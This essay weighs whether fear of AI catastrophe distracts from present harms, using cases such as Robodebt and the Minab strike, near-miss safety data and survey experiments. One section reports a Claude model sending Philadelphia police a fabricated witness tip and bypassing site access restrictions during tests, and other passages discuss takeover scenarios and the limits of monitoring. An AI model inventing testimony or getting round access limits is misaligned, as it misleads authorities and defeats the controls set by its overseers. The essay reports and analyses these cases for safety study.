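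The author thinks the ending is very unlikely, partly because the public already distrusts technology companies and would probably force governments to regulate them first. In the story, AI also stops making large advances, which has not happened. The warning still applies despite this mistake, because people can rely too much on an excellent system if their confidence in it grows faster than its reliability, and an excellent system is easier to trust with something important.

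### The Argument from Human Frailty

If human failings are what would make AI disastrous, fixing those failings might seem to be enough. Swoboda and colleagues, who also reconstructed the Distraction Argument, found this line of thought in press interviews and experts' comments and named it the Argument from Human Frailty. By frailty they mean such things as limited knowledge, bias, recklessness and selfishness, in organisations as well as in individuals. It can affect how people design AI, how they use it and how they regulate it. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, for example, blamed "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". The argument runs as follows:

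1. AI can pose an existential risk only if human frailty plays a part.
2. If so, people can reduce existential risk from AI by reducing the relevant kinds of frailty.
3. Therefore, people can reduce existential risk from AI in this way.
4. There are good reasons to reduce these kinds of frailty anyway.
5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend significant resources on scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.

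Therefore, there is little need to spend significant resources on such scenarios.

The argument is appealing because part of its logic is sound. If a disaster cannot happen without human failings, removing all of them would prevent it. But nobody can remove every failing, and removing most of them may achieve little. For example, if any one of ten failings at a laboratory would be enough to let a dangerous AI escape, the AI could still escape after the laboratory fixed nine. Premise 2 is plausible if it means that fixing failings helps, but the conclusion follows only if fixing them helps so much that little else is worth doing.

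Premise 1 is also open to challenge. Swoboda and colleagues imagine researchers who work separately and behave sensibly, but whose discoveries are dangerous in combination. A defender of the argument can reply that combining the discoveries carelessly is a human failing too. But anyone who answers every example this way will attribute all harm from technology to human frailty, by tracing decisions back far enough. Premise 1 would then be trivially true and would not help a government decide what to fix.

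Anyone making this argument therefore has to specify which failings matter, and doing so may require the research dismissed in premise 5. An inspector who has only looked for biased decisions may not think to check whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test. People learned to worry about that by thinking about how AI might escape control. As Swoboda and colleagues point out, work on doomsday scenarios could be part of the effort to reduce human frailty. They add that a society could pay for both kinds of work, and that anyone who thinks this is too expensive needs to show that it is.

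Even a society that knew which failings to fix might be unable to fix them well enough. Swoboda and colleagues cite researchers who argue that people's physical and mental limits prevent them from monitoring very advanced AI adequately. In the example of the five checks, better staff and more money might raise the share of dangerous projects that each check catches from 50% to 90%. But if a superintelligence could get past each improved check 95% of the time, it would get past all five about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Institutions usually improve by learning from their mistakes, but humanity may have only one chance to respond correctly to a superintelligence.

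All this matters only if superintelligence is possible and dangerous, which the Argument from Human Frailty does not address. Someone who is sure that AI will never greatly surpass people could reasonably accept the conclusion, but it would then rest on that forecast, and the premises about human frailty would do little to support it. Experts' forecasts differ widely. Swoboda and colleagues note that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of modern AI, disagree so much about the danger that at least one of them must be fundamentally wrong.

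The argument's claim that people can reduce their failings is also oddly optimistic. One reader of Kendiukhov's post suggested that pessimists about AI often agree that people could solve the problem but think they won't, because the organisations involved are not competent enough. Such a pessimist could accept the first four premises and still want research on superintelligence, in case the reforms never come.

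### Robodebt

The blunders at OpenAI and Meta were mostly short-lived, but the Australian government's Robodebt scheme lasted for years after government lawyers had advised against its method. The scheme used simple automation rather than modern AI.

Welfare payments in Australia depended on how much a person earned each fortnight. Robodebt took a person's income over a longer period, usually a year, from tax records, spread it evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared. A student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in total, and claim benefits in the other 13 fortnights, correctly declaring no income. Averaging would give an income of A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights, so the student would appear to have hidden A$13,000. The student would then have to find old payslips or bank statements to prove otherwise.

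The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in late 2014 that averaging of this kind was not consistent with the law. Yet the proposal that went to ministers in 2015 indicated that the scheme required no new legislation. A pilot began that year, and the full scheme followed in 2016.

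By early 2017 claimants, journalists and some frontline staff were complaining about the scheme. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the government, investigated it, but the commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office about the legal advice. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone did not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the government did not appeal to a higher one, so most claimants never heard of the ruling. In 2018 an outside law firm also advised that the method was unlawful, but the department left the firm's opinion in draft.

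The government did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, nearly five years after the first legal warning, as a Federal Court test case neared its conclusion. In 2021, a judge of the court found that the government had wrongly collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 people.

The commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Greater institutional capacity might not have prevented it, because the government already had competent lawyers who had given correct advice. Bureaucratic dysfunction is a better explanation, since the people who understood the error had no power to stop the scheme. Those with that power had promised large savings from it and had good reason not to ask whether it was legal.

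No one appears to have shown that attention to AI catastrophe played any part in this. The crucial decisions came well before the letters of 2023 made extinction a subject of everyday politics, and the wish to save money and recover overpayments explains them well enough. Distraction seems an unlikely explanation, since several of the officials had the relevant advice.

### The Philadelphia tip

A much smaller failure occurred in July 2026 at Anthropic, a company that pays far more attention to AI catastrophe than the Australian welfare department did. Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026). On 18 July the model reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings,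 and filled in the tip form.

According to the news site Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area at the time. The page contained no description of the killer.

Anthropic's staff had a chance to prevent this when they wrote the model's instructions. They forbade it to open or log in to accounts, buy things, give out personal data or send anything destructive. But Bot Mutiny quotes the company as saying that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". A false tip to the police is arguably destructive, so the model may have broken one of the rules, even though they left a gap for forms.

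The police could have noticed next, because the tip was in their website's records, but Fortune reports that the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. As a result, detectives avoided a false lead, but nobody in Philadelphia learned that an AI system was inventing witnesses.

That left only Anthropic's logs, where the company found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model had sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police nine days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), and disclosed it publicly on 9 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

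Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also covers cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. The company judged that every case it had identified so far had "minimal real-world impact". Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that it still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour. Anthropic also said it was changing how it trains its models.

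Any organisation might forget to mention forms in a set of instructions. Taking ten weeks to find out is more worrying, because it suggests that Anthropic could run tests faster than it could check what had happened in them, which would be a shortage of institutional capacity. Complacency could also have caused the delay, if staff assumed that a routine test of a smaller model was unlikely to produce anything worth reading.

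The distraction hypothesis is easier to believe here than in the case of Robodebt. While the tip went unread, Anthropic published reports on more serious cybersecurity incidents on 30 July and 9 September, and on 12 September its chief executive called for a slowdown to avert catastrophe. Staff who were looking for dangerous behaviour may have had less time to look for petty misbehaviour. But this is a guess, and to support it somebody would have to find out how Anthropic divided its staff's time that summer and whether anyone would otherwise have read the logs sooner.

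An equally plausible guess is that concern about catastrophic risk helped lead Anthropic to find and disclose the tip. The disclosure was part of an effort to publish more about its models' behaviour and alignment, which Anthropic cares about largely because of catastrophic risk. A company without that concern might never have searched its logs for this sort of thing, or might not have disclosed what it found.

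### The school in Minab

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026, and that day a strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by Palantir, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. A single team checking them one by one in that time would have had less than 90 seconds for each. Many people can check targets at the same time, and they may have done much of the work in advance, but the pace suggests how little time there could have been to reconsider a target.

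Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Different people would be responsible in each case. If the intelligence was out of date, those who maintained the target records could have noticed that the building was a school. If someone gave a warning, the failure lies with whoever received it and did nothing, much as in Robodebt. If officers approved the target mainly because software had recommended it, the last human check was only a formality.

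Nobody outside the US government can yet say which of these accounts is right. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. But a human decision is a poor safeguard if the person making it has old information and very little time.

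Without the findings, the public also cannot tell whether the military has corrected what went wrong, or how long that took. Nothing could undo the strike, but the military could have updated its target records or changed its approval procedure within days.

No one appears to have shown that attention to AI catastrophe caused any of the alleged failings. The urgency of the first day of a war would be enough to explain hurried checks, and armies bombed the wrong buildings because of old maps long before superintelligence was a concern. If the allegations are true, though, Minab is some evidence for Kendiukhov's broader claim. A military that ignored a warning about a school might also ignore a warning that a nuclear early-warning system had raised a false alarm, and this could happen without a highly capable or hostile AI.

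### Neglect before the alarm

Curtis, Gillespie and Lockey (2022) argued in *AI-deploying organizations are key to addressing ‘perfect storm’ of AI risks* that proposals for reducing harm from AI had concentrated on regulation and educating the public, and had rarely emphasised what the organisations that build and use AI needed to do themselves. They wrote this ten months before the pause letter. If talk of extinction had pushed institutional failure out of view, one would expect complaints like theirs to start after that talk spread in 2023.

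Curtis and colleagues thought this mattered because law seldom keeps up with technology and organisations were failing to put their stated principles into practice. About 95% of the more than 6,000 people they surveyed in the United States, Canada, Britain, Germany and Australia regarded principles such as privacy, human oversight and accountability as important for trusting AI. Companies and governments had produced many documents endorsing such principles, but many organisations did not know how to apply them. The documents could encourage complacency by giving the impression that somebody was managing the risks when often nobody was.

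Public concern about harm from AI was already widespread. In the same survey, 63% disagreed that existing safeguards were sufficient to make AI safe, or were unsure. Most respondents expected mass surveillance, fake online content, cyber-attacks and breaches of data privacy to affect large numbers of citizens within ten years. But according to Curtis and colleagues, the organisations responsible for much of this harm got too little attention.

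Curtis and colleagues did not measure how much attention organisations received, so their complaint of neglect rests on their judgement as professional researchers of organisations. The neglect may also have worsened after 2023. But they were already describing it in 2022, so fear of extinction cannot be its original cause. Institutional failure mostly happens out of sight, and the people best placed to report it are often those a report would embarrass, so it would get little attention even if nobody had ever worried about superintelligence.

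## The case that the two concerns support each other

Work on present harm and work on catastrophe may help each other. One reason to think so is that the failures behind Robodebt and the unread Philadelphia tip would do far more damage at a company building more dangerous AI. The two kinds of work could support each other in at least four ways. Small and large failures may have the same causes. Ordinary harms may build up into a catastrophe. People who learn that AI is dangerous in one way may become alert to other dangers. And groups with different worries may back the same measure. These claims depend on different facts, so any of them could be true even if the others are false.

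### Shared causes

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, devotes a chapter to accidents inside organisations and describes several disasters in which competition was not to blame. In 1979 a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax after a procedural failure and poor maintenance, killing at least 66 people. In the same year, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States failed to notice a closed valve because a maintenance tag was hanging over the indicator lights.

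The chapter also includes a short story about an AI company. Its chief risk officer warns that the next model could help criminals break into critical systems, but the other executives are unconcerned and the officer reluctantly signs off. An inexperienced hacker then uses the model to get further into a large bank's network than anyone had before, though the attack fails. The company blocks the hacker's technique but makes no fundamental changes. When the risk officer asks to delay an even larger model, the chief executive replies that everything turned out fine last time. The officer resigns, and terrorists later use the new model to steal nuclear and biological secrets from government systems.

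After the bank hack, the executives treated a lucky escape as a sign that their safeguards were good enough. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want AI developers to investigate smaller failures and harms to society instead of accepting them as a normal part of business. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) similarly argues that developers could prevent "both everyday misbehavior and large-scale crises" if they managed their incentives and culture as other high-risk industries do.

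Some evidence suggests that the mistake in the story is common. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argued that managers fail to learn from near misses because they count them as successes and so feel safer. Airlines do better, but Madsen found, using data from 1990 to 2007, that they learned from a near miss only if it belonged to a recognised category that had caused accidents before, according to Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015). AI agents produce many failures that fit no established category, and few of the established categories have yet caused a disaster.

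Shared causes make the two concerns complementary only if somebody corrects the underlying habit as well as the latest error. If Anthropic had responded to the false police tip merely by forbidding its models to submit forms, it would have prevented further false tips but not learned why nobody had read the logs.

### Do small failures predict large ones?

If small and large failures have the same causes, organisations with many small failures should have more large ones. In 1931 the safety researcher Herbert Heinrich reported 300 near misses and 29 minor injuries for every major injury, a ratio that became known as the safety triangle. Later researchers struggled to replicate it, partly because they could not get his data.

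*Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a mine's smaller incidents in one year predicted a fatal event there in the next, using data on 27,466 American mines between 2000 and 2012. Larger mines have more incidents of every kind, so the study ran the analysis both with and without an adjustment for hours worked.

| One more of these in a year | Chance of a fatal event the next year is multiplied by | After adjusting for hours worked |
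|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 1.08 | 1.02 |
| Injury needing treatment but no time off | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Injury causing lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |

After the adjustment, near misses still predicted deaths but most injuries did not. The effect of one near miss is small, but a mine with ten more near misses than another of the same size would be about 22% more likely to have a death the next year (1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22). The adjustment may also hide part of the real effect, so Moore and colleagues treat the two columns as upper and lower bounds.

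Lesser injuries may have less in common with the causes of death than near misses do. About a third of the injuries that caused lost working days came from handling materials, which was not among the ten main causes of death. Nearly three quarters of the near misses were roof falls, which can easily kill. The pattern is not perfect, because handling materials was also the main cause of permanently disabling injuries. But it suggests that a small failure is a better warning when it could have been a large one.

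Watching the wrong failures can even be dangerous. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy* reports that improving injury rates had given BP's executives a false sense of security. Meanwhile, budget cuts had reduced the number of operators and the money for training them, and attempts to replace a safety drum from the 1950s had failed because of concerns about cost. Five years later the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded while drilling for BP. Insurance Journal (2012) reported the board's finding that BP and the rig's operator had again concentrated on worker injuries and paid too little attention to the hazards of the drilling itself.

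The safety researcher Andrew Hale, quoted in *Beyond the Safety Triangle*, says that a large release of flammable chemicals usually kills more people than objects falling from scaffolding, and that the two have few causes in common. A plant would therefore be wrong to assume that it had prevented the first because it had reduced the second. An AI company could make a similar mistake by concluding that its agents are under control because its models produce fewer offensive answers each year.

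Progress on a present harm can also increase the danger of catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that companies often train models to satisfy users, which makes the models less likely to produce toxic language. But users also prefer cleverer assistants, so the same training improves a model's ability to plan and write code, and therefore to do harm. Shared causes give a company good reason to find out why its monitoring failed, but they don't mean that every improvement to current products will make future ones safer.

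### Ordinary harms that build up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two views of existential risk from AI. On the decisive view, the risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that leads to extinction or to a decline from which humanity cannot recover. The philosopher Toby Ord takes this view, writing that a true existential catastrophe must be a single decisive event. On the accumulative view, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total does not.

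Her main example is set in 2040 and runs roughly as follows:

1. Criminals break into household devices such as smart refrigerators, at first to steal people's identities.
2. AI-run networks of hijacked devices become able to attack power grids and communications.
3. Meanwhile, fake videos and personalised propaganda destroy trust in public information, automation eliminates nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and AI trading makes markets unstable.
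4. A cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once.
5. The blackouts crash the financial markets, and people riot. AI systems in hospitals and communications start to fail too.
6. Distrust and division obstruct attempts to restore order, and governments are too busy at home to help one another.
7. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

Only the fourth step looks like the start of an AI catastrophe. The job losses and propaganda in the third step help determine what happens after the blackout, although they did not cause it. A society with stable markets and trusted officials might suffer the same attack, lose many lives and still recover.

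*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes a similar danger in more general terms. A polycrisis is a set of interacting crises that together do more harm than they would separately. Bales argues only that three claims are each plausible enough to deserve more study: that AI will cause several distinct harms, that these will make one another much worse, and that the result will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

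If Bales is right about the second claim, people who compare harms one at a time will undervalue work on many of them. Suppose a wave of cyberattacks would do 10 units of harm on its own, and widespread disinformation would do 5. Together they would do 30, because many people would no longer believe official advice on how to protect themselves. Someone who considered disinformation in isolation would value preventing it at 5 units. But if the cyberattacks are coming anyway, preventing the disinformation would avoid 30 − 10 = 20 units of harm.

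He gives four ways one harm could leave society less able to deal with others. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and weaken the state. Responding to repeated attacks could use up money and staff, and people could become so tired of disasters that they stop trying. Rich and powerful people could buy protection from the damage and so have little reason to stop it. Disinformation could make it hard for people to agree on what is wrong.

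From there he sees three routes to catastrophe. A few people, companies or states could gain lasting control over everyone else. People could hand over so many decisions to AI systems that nobody could take them back. Or AI systems could seize power by force, and they would need less ability to do so if society had already given them much of its power and could no longer organise resistance. Someone who fears only an AI takeover would therefore still have a reason to care about inequality and disinformation.

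### Are these chains too loose to guide anyone?

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that the accumulative view is of little use for assessing or reducing risk because nobody can track how so many small disruptions add up. She replies that the view's complexity is an advantage, because it gives people reason to monitor how harms interact and to look for signs that a system is close to failing. She also hopes that computer simulations will refine the hypothesis. This research programme is reasonable, but the simulations will not help a ministry choose between two projects until someone has built them and checked them against real events.

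Even when a long chain of events is plausible, its probability is hard to estimate. If a chain has six steps and each has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all six happen is 1 in 64. If each step has a 20% chance, it is 1 in 15,625. Few people could say with confidence which figure is closer to the truth for the steps between a hacked refrigerator and a world war. There may also be thousands of other chains, which would raise the total risk but make it even harder to know which harm to tackle first.

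With enough effort, a writer could connect almost any social problem to the collapse of civilisation. Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social harm has existential implications, but leaves open where the threshold lies. A biased hiring program might fall below it. The people it rejects would have just as good a complaint either way, but a funder who cared about bias only as a step towards collapse would have no reason to help them.

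She also responds to the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. She says the modern world is much more tightly connected, and that Covid-19 showed how fast a local crisis can become global. Covid is an awkward example, though, because economies and supply chains largely recovered.

Accumulation may also need more time than there is. Bales assumes that change will be slow enough for people to keep up with and that no AI agents will pursue unlimited goals. Amodei said in September 2026 that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. If he was right, a takeover might happen before a slow erosion of trust had much effect. Bales replies that even a short period of slower change could matter.

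The accumulative view nevertheless corrects an omission. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to criticise a model of how humanity might survive AI, and suspects that the model's omission reflects how many people in AI safety picture the causes of disaster. But the accumulative view does not refute the distraction hypothesis. Richards and colleagues already accepted that solving present problems would also reduce the risk of extinction. If present harms can build up into a catastrophe, any money that fear of superintelligence diverts from work on disinformation does more damage than it first appears to.

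### Alarm that spreads

Zvi Mowshowitz argued in 2025 that the two concerns are mostly complements. He was responding to survey experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, which tested whether headlines about extinction reduce people's concern about present harm. He reasoned that hearing a new reason to fear AI usually doesn't make people less afraid of its other dangers, and often makes them more afraid. He also thought that measures against one danger mostly help with the other or have no effect on it.

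Concern about one danger can raise concern about another only if people think of the dangers as related. The airline research suggests why they might not. A story about a biased hiring program may make rogue agents seem more worrying to a reader who sees it as a story about AI, but a reader who sees it as a story about discrimination may think about employers and the courts instead. Alarm about AI may also fail to raise concern about institutions, since someone who is frightened of a superintelligence won't necessarily wonder whether the local regulator has enough staff.

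Spillover can also be negative. If Mowshowitz is right that officials who disliked campaigns about bias stopped listening to anything called safety, they connected the two concerns but dismissed both. Bales suggests, more hopefully, that dramatic accidents might lead governments to regulate AI more carefully, which would reduce other harms, and that people living through a polycrisis might become warier of a takeover. He doubts this wariness would leave them better off overall, because the same crises would have weakened their ability to act on it.

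Mowshowitz grants that attention can be scarce, especially in politics, and that anyone with a fixed amount of money for reducing harm has to choose how to spend it. His argument is therefore strongest for what individuals worry about and weakest for budgets.

### Agreement without shared reasons

People with different concerns can support the same law. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases in which people accept a decision without agreeing on the deeper reasons for it. For example, two judges may both find a contract void, one because it was unfair and the other because it was economically harmful. In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that researchers concerned with near-term AI risk and those concerned with long-term risk should cooperate on selected policies through such agreements.

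Suppose a legislature is considering a law that would make companies report serious AI failures to a regulator. One group supports it because it wants to know when software wrongly cuts off benefits, and another because it wants to know when an agent escapes its test environment. They can campaign together without agreeing on how likely extinction is. But they may disagree about which systems the law should cover. A law limited to the most powerful models would apply to the escaping agent but not to a scheme like Robodebt, which used simple arithmetic.

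The 2023 pause letter did not produce this sort of agreement, although Gebru and colleagues accepted some of its recommendations. The letter combined its proposals with a warning about nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, so anyone who signed appeared to endorse the warning too. People who signed the Center for AI Safety's statement two months later agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority, but the statement proposed no particular measure.

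Arvind Narayanan's change of mind is probably the most striking evidence for the coalition argument, because he once held the opposing view. In 2025 he publicly admitted that he had been wrong about distraction, and said he had changed his view more than a year earlier. He distinguished two versions of the worry, one about individuals' opinions and the other about the advocacy coalitions that influence policy, and thought events had supported neither. In his view, the AI safety and AI ethics camps had repeatedly benefited from each other since President Biden's 2023 executive order, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

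If Narayanan is right, the two groups may not need to agree formally. A government under pressure from two quarrelling groups can put both sets of demands into one document, as Biden's order arguably did. But Narayanan was judging examples he had followed, and he did not estimate what either group would have achieved alone.

A campaign in 2025 brought the two concerns closer together. Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. The ban threatened laws on deepfakes and children's safety as well as bills on catastrophic risk. Child-safety campaigners, musicians, state attorneys general and groups worried about extinction all opposed it, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

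This coalition had nearly lost an important ally two days earlier. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a state with a law against copying musicians' voices, had accepted a five-year ban with exemptions for laws on child safety and on performers' voices and likenesses. A state law about catastrophic risk would have had no such exemption. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day after campaigners objected that the exemptions were too weak. Many senators simply wanted to protect the powers of the states, and it is easier to agree on blocking a bill than on writing one, so the lopsided vote is weak evidence of how strong the AI coalition was.

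In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Its preamble mentioned economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties as well as extinction. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. They were an unusually wide range of people, though signing required little of them.

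No comparable alliance formed around Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown, even though one of its steps, giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, would seem to suit critics who want companies to be accountable. Gebru instead suspected regulatory capture. Incompletely theorized agreement lets people support a policy while setting aside their reasons for it, but Gebru objected to the power of the companies making the proposal. A coalition that includes those companies may have to accept less support from the people who most distrust them.

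### One budget for both

The main reply to all four arguments is that agreeing in principle does not give anyone more money or time. Harms can reinforce each other while the efforts to prevent them compete for the same people. This competition is part of how Bales's polycrisis works. Covid took up so much of Britain's medical, scientific and government capacity that the health system had little to spare at the pandemic's peak. If an AI-enabled cyberattack had a similar effect on a government's technical staff, work on biased software would suffer because both problems were real and urgent.

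Some proposals to combine the two concerns would make the choice between them more explicit. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that the boundaries of a field affect whom researchers work with, what they read and whom politicians treat as experts. A single field of AI safety might therefore help people who study bias and people who study catastrophe learn from one another. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini also want each project to be judged on its merits, so projects on bias and on catastrophe could compete for the same funding.

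Kasirzadeh wants research on how social harms accumulate to receive as much attention as research on superintelligence. A foundation that spent $80 million on superintelligence and $20 million on accumulating harms could balance the two by moving $30 million from the first to the second. It could also raise another $60 million for accumulating harms, so that neither side lost funding. Her argument gives a reason to change the balance, but it can't show which option a foundation would choose.

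The same problem arises inside companies. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that at least 30% of an AI laboratory's research scientists should work on safety. A laboratory with 1,000 scientists would then have 300 working on safety, perhaps many more than before, and both concerns could gain researchers. But once those 300 were in place, moving a scientist from testing for bias to testing for dangerous agents would leave one fewer working on bias, unless the same test could serve both purposes.

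## Does fear of catastrophe weaken people's concern about present harm?

A laboratory has a limited number of safety researchers to divide among problems. People's concern isn't limited in the same way, but fear of catastrophe might still reduce their concern about present harm. The most direct evidence on this comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, who ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

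### Three experiments with headlines

Each experiment had four groups. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read five about immediate risks, a third read five about AI's benefits, and the control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that any difference in people's answers would come from the content, not the tone.

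They recruited different participants for each study through Prolific, an online survey platform, and balanced the samples for ideology and gender. Study 1 took place in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, Study 2 in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 in June with 4,800 Americans.

Participants then rated several possible outcomes of AI. In Study 1, they rated how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Hoes and Gilardi call this measure capability, but they came to suspect that it mixed up a harm's probability with its severity. In Study 2, they therefore asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it occurred. Study 3 included all three measures.

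The headlines about existential risk did make people more afraid of it. They raised the rating of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. If this fear pushed out concern about present harm, the same headlines should have lowered the ratings of immediate risks. The main text of the article reports seven comparisons that test this:

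| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Change in points | P value | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
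| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its P value is below 0.05. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three studies, and with that many tests, three or four should pass the threshold by chance (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5). Adjusting for this raises the P values, so a result has to be stronger to count as significant. For example, the P value for the rise in perceived likelihood in Study 2 goes from 0.03 before adjustment to 0.37 after, far above the threshold.

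### A fall that did not recur

The awkward result is that people in Study 2 who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. The distraction hypothesis predicts something like this, because a person who has just read about the end of humanity may think that biased hiring matters less by comparison. The adjusted P value of 0.051 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, but that is not a good reason to ignore the result.

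Study 3 is a better reason to doubt the fall in Study 2. It had 60% more participants, and the impact rating rose slightly. The true effect in Study 3, estimated from its P value, was probably between about −0.2 and +0.4, a range that excludes a fall as large as the one in Study 2. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 points, which could easily be due to chance.

Even so, the gap between the two studies is wider than chance usually produces, and the studies differed in ways that could matter. Half the participants in Study 2 were British. Each participant there also rated only one statement about immediate risks, while those in Study 3 rated all of them. Perhaps people are more likely to compare job losses with extinction when they rate a single statement about them than when they rate a whole list of harms.

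Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a fair summary of the table and more careful than the article's title. Hoes was also careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that debate about long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

Zvi Mowshowitz went further in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, writing that reading about existential risk seemed to "clearly increase" concern about immediate risks, at least as much as reading about the immediate risks themselves did. Six of the seven changes in the table are increases, but "clearly" is too strong. In Study 1, immediate concern rose by 0.18 points and existential concern by 0.28. If survey points were resources, the displacement rate would be −0.18/0.28 ≈ −0.64. But this increase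 in immediate concern is the only one that remains significant after the adjustment, and it comes from the question that Hoes and Gilardi later distrusted. Four of the seven comparisons also share the participants in Study 3, so they are not independent evidence.

Mowshowitz is more persuasive when he disputes another of the article's claims, that people are much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. Participants in Study 3 did rate immediate risks as more likely, but a person can think a disaster unlikely and still worry about it a lot. The three main measures covered what people expected from AI, not how worried they were. Participants also rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate risks, and even of AI's benefits, which is hard to believe if they were picturing human extinction.

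### What the experiments leave open

Participants read five headlines, which takes a minute or two, and answered questions straight afterwards. People who follow AI news have been reading such headlines for years. A small effect could build up over that time, or it could fade within a day.

Longer exposure can change people's minds about catastrophe. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after an hour of talk, debate and questions at Harvard about whether superhuman AI would kill everyone. The median estimate of the probability of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power rose from about 50% to about 70%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. The audience had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and Soares both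 spoke at the event and co-wrote the study. The main limitation for the distraction hypothesis is that nobody asked the audience about present harm. Adding a question about it before and after the event would have made the study a small test of whether concern about catastrophe displaces concern about present harm.

In the Zurich experiments, comparing people who read about extinction with a control group who read nothing shows what happens when an editor adds a story about extinction. But critics such as Richards and colleagues fear that such stories replace those about biased software or surveillance. Testing this would require comparing the group that read about extinction with the group that read about immediate risks. Mowshowitz's reading of the results suggests that even a replacement would do little harm, but the article's main text gives no figures for that comparison.

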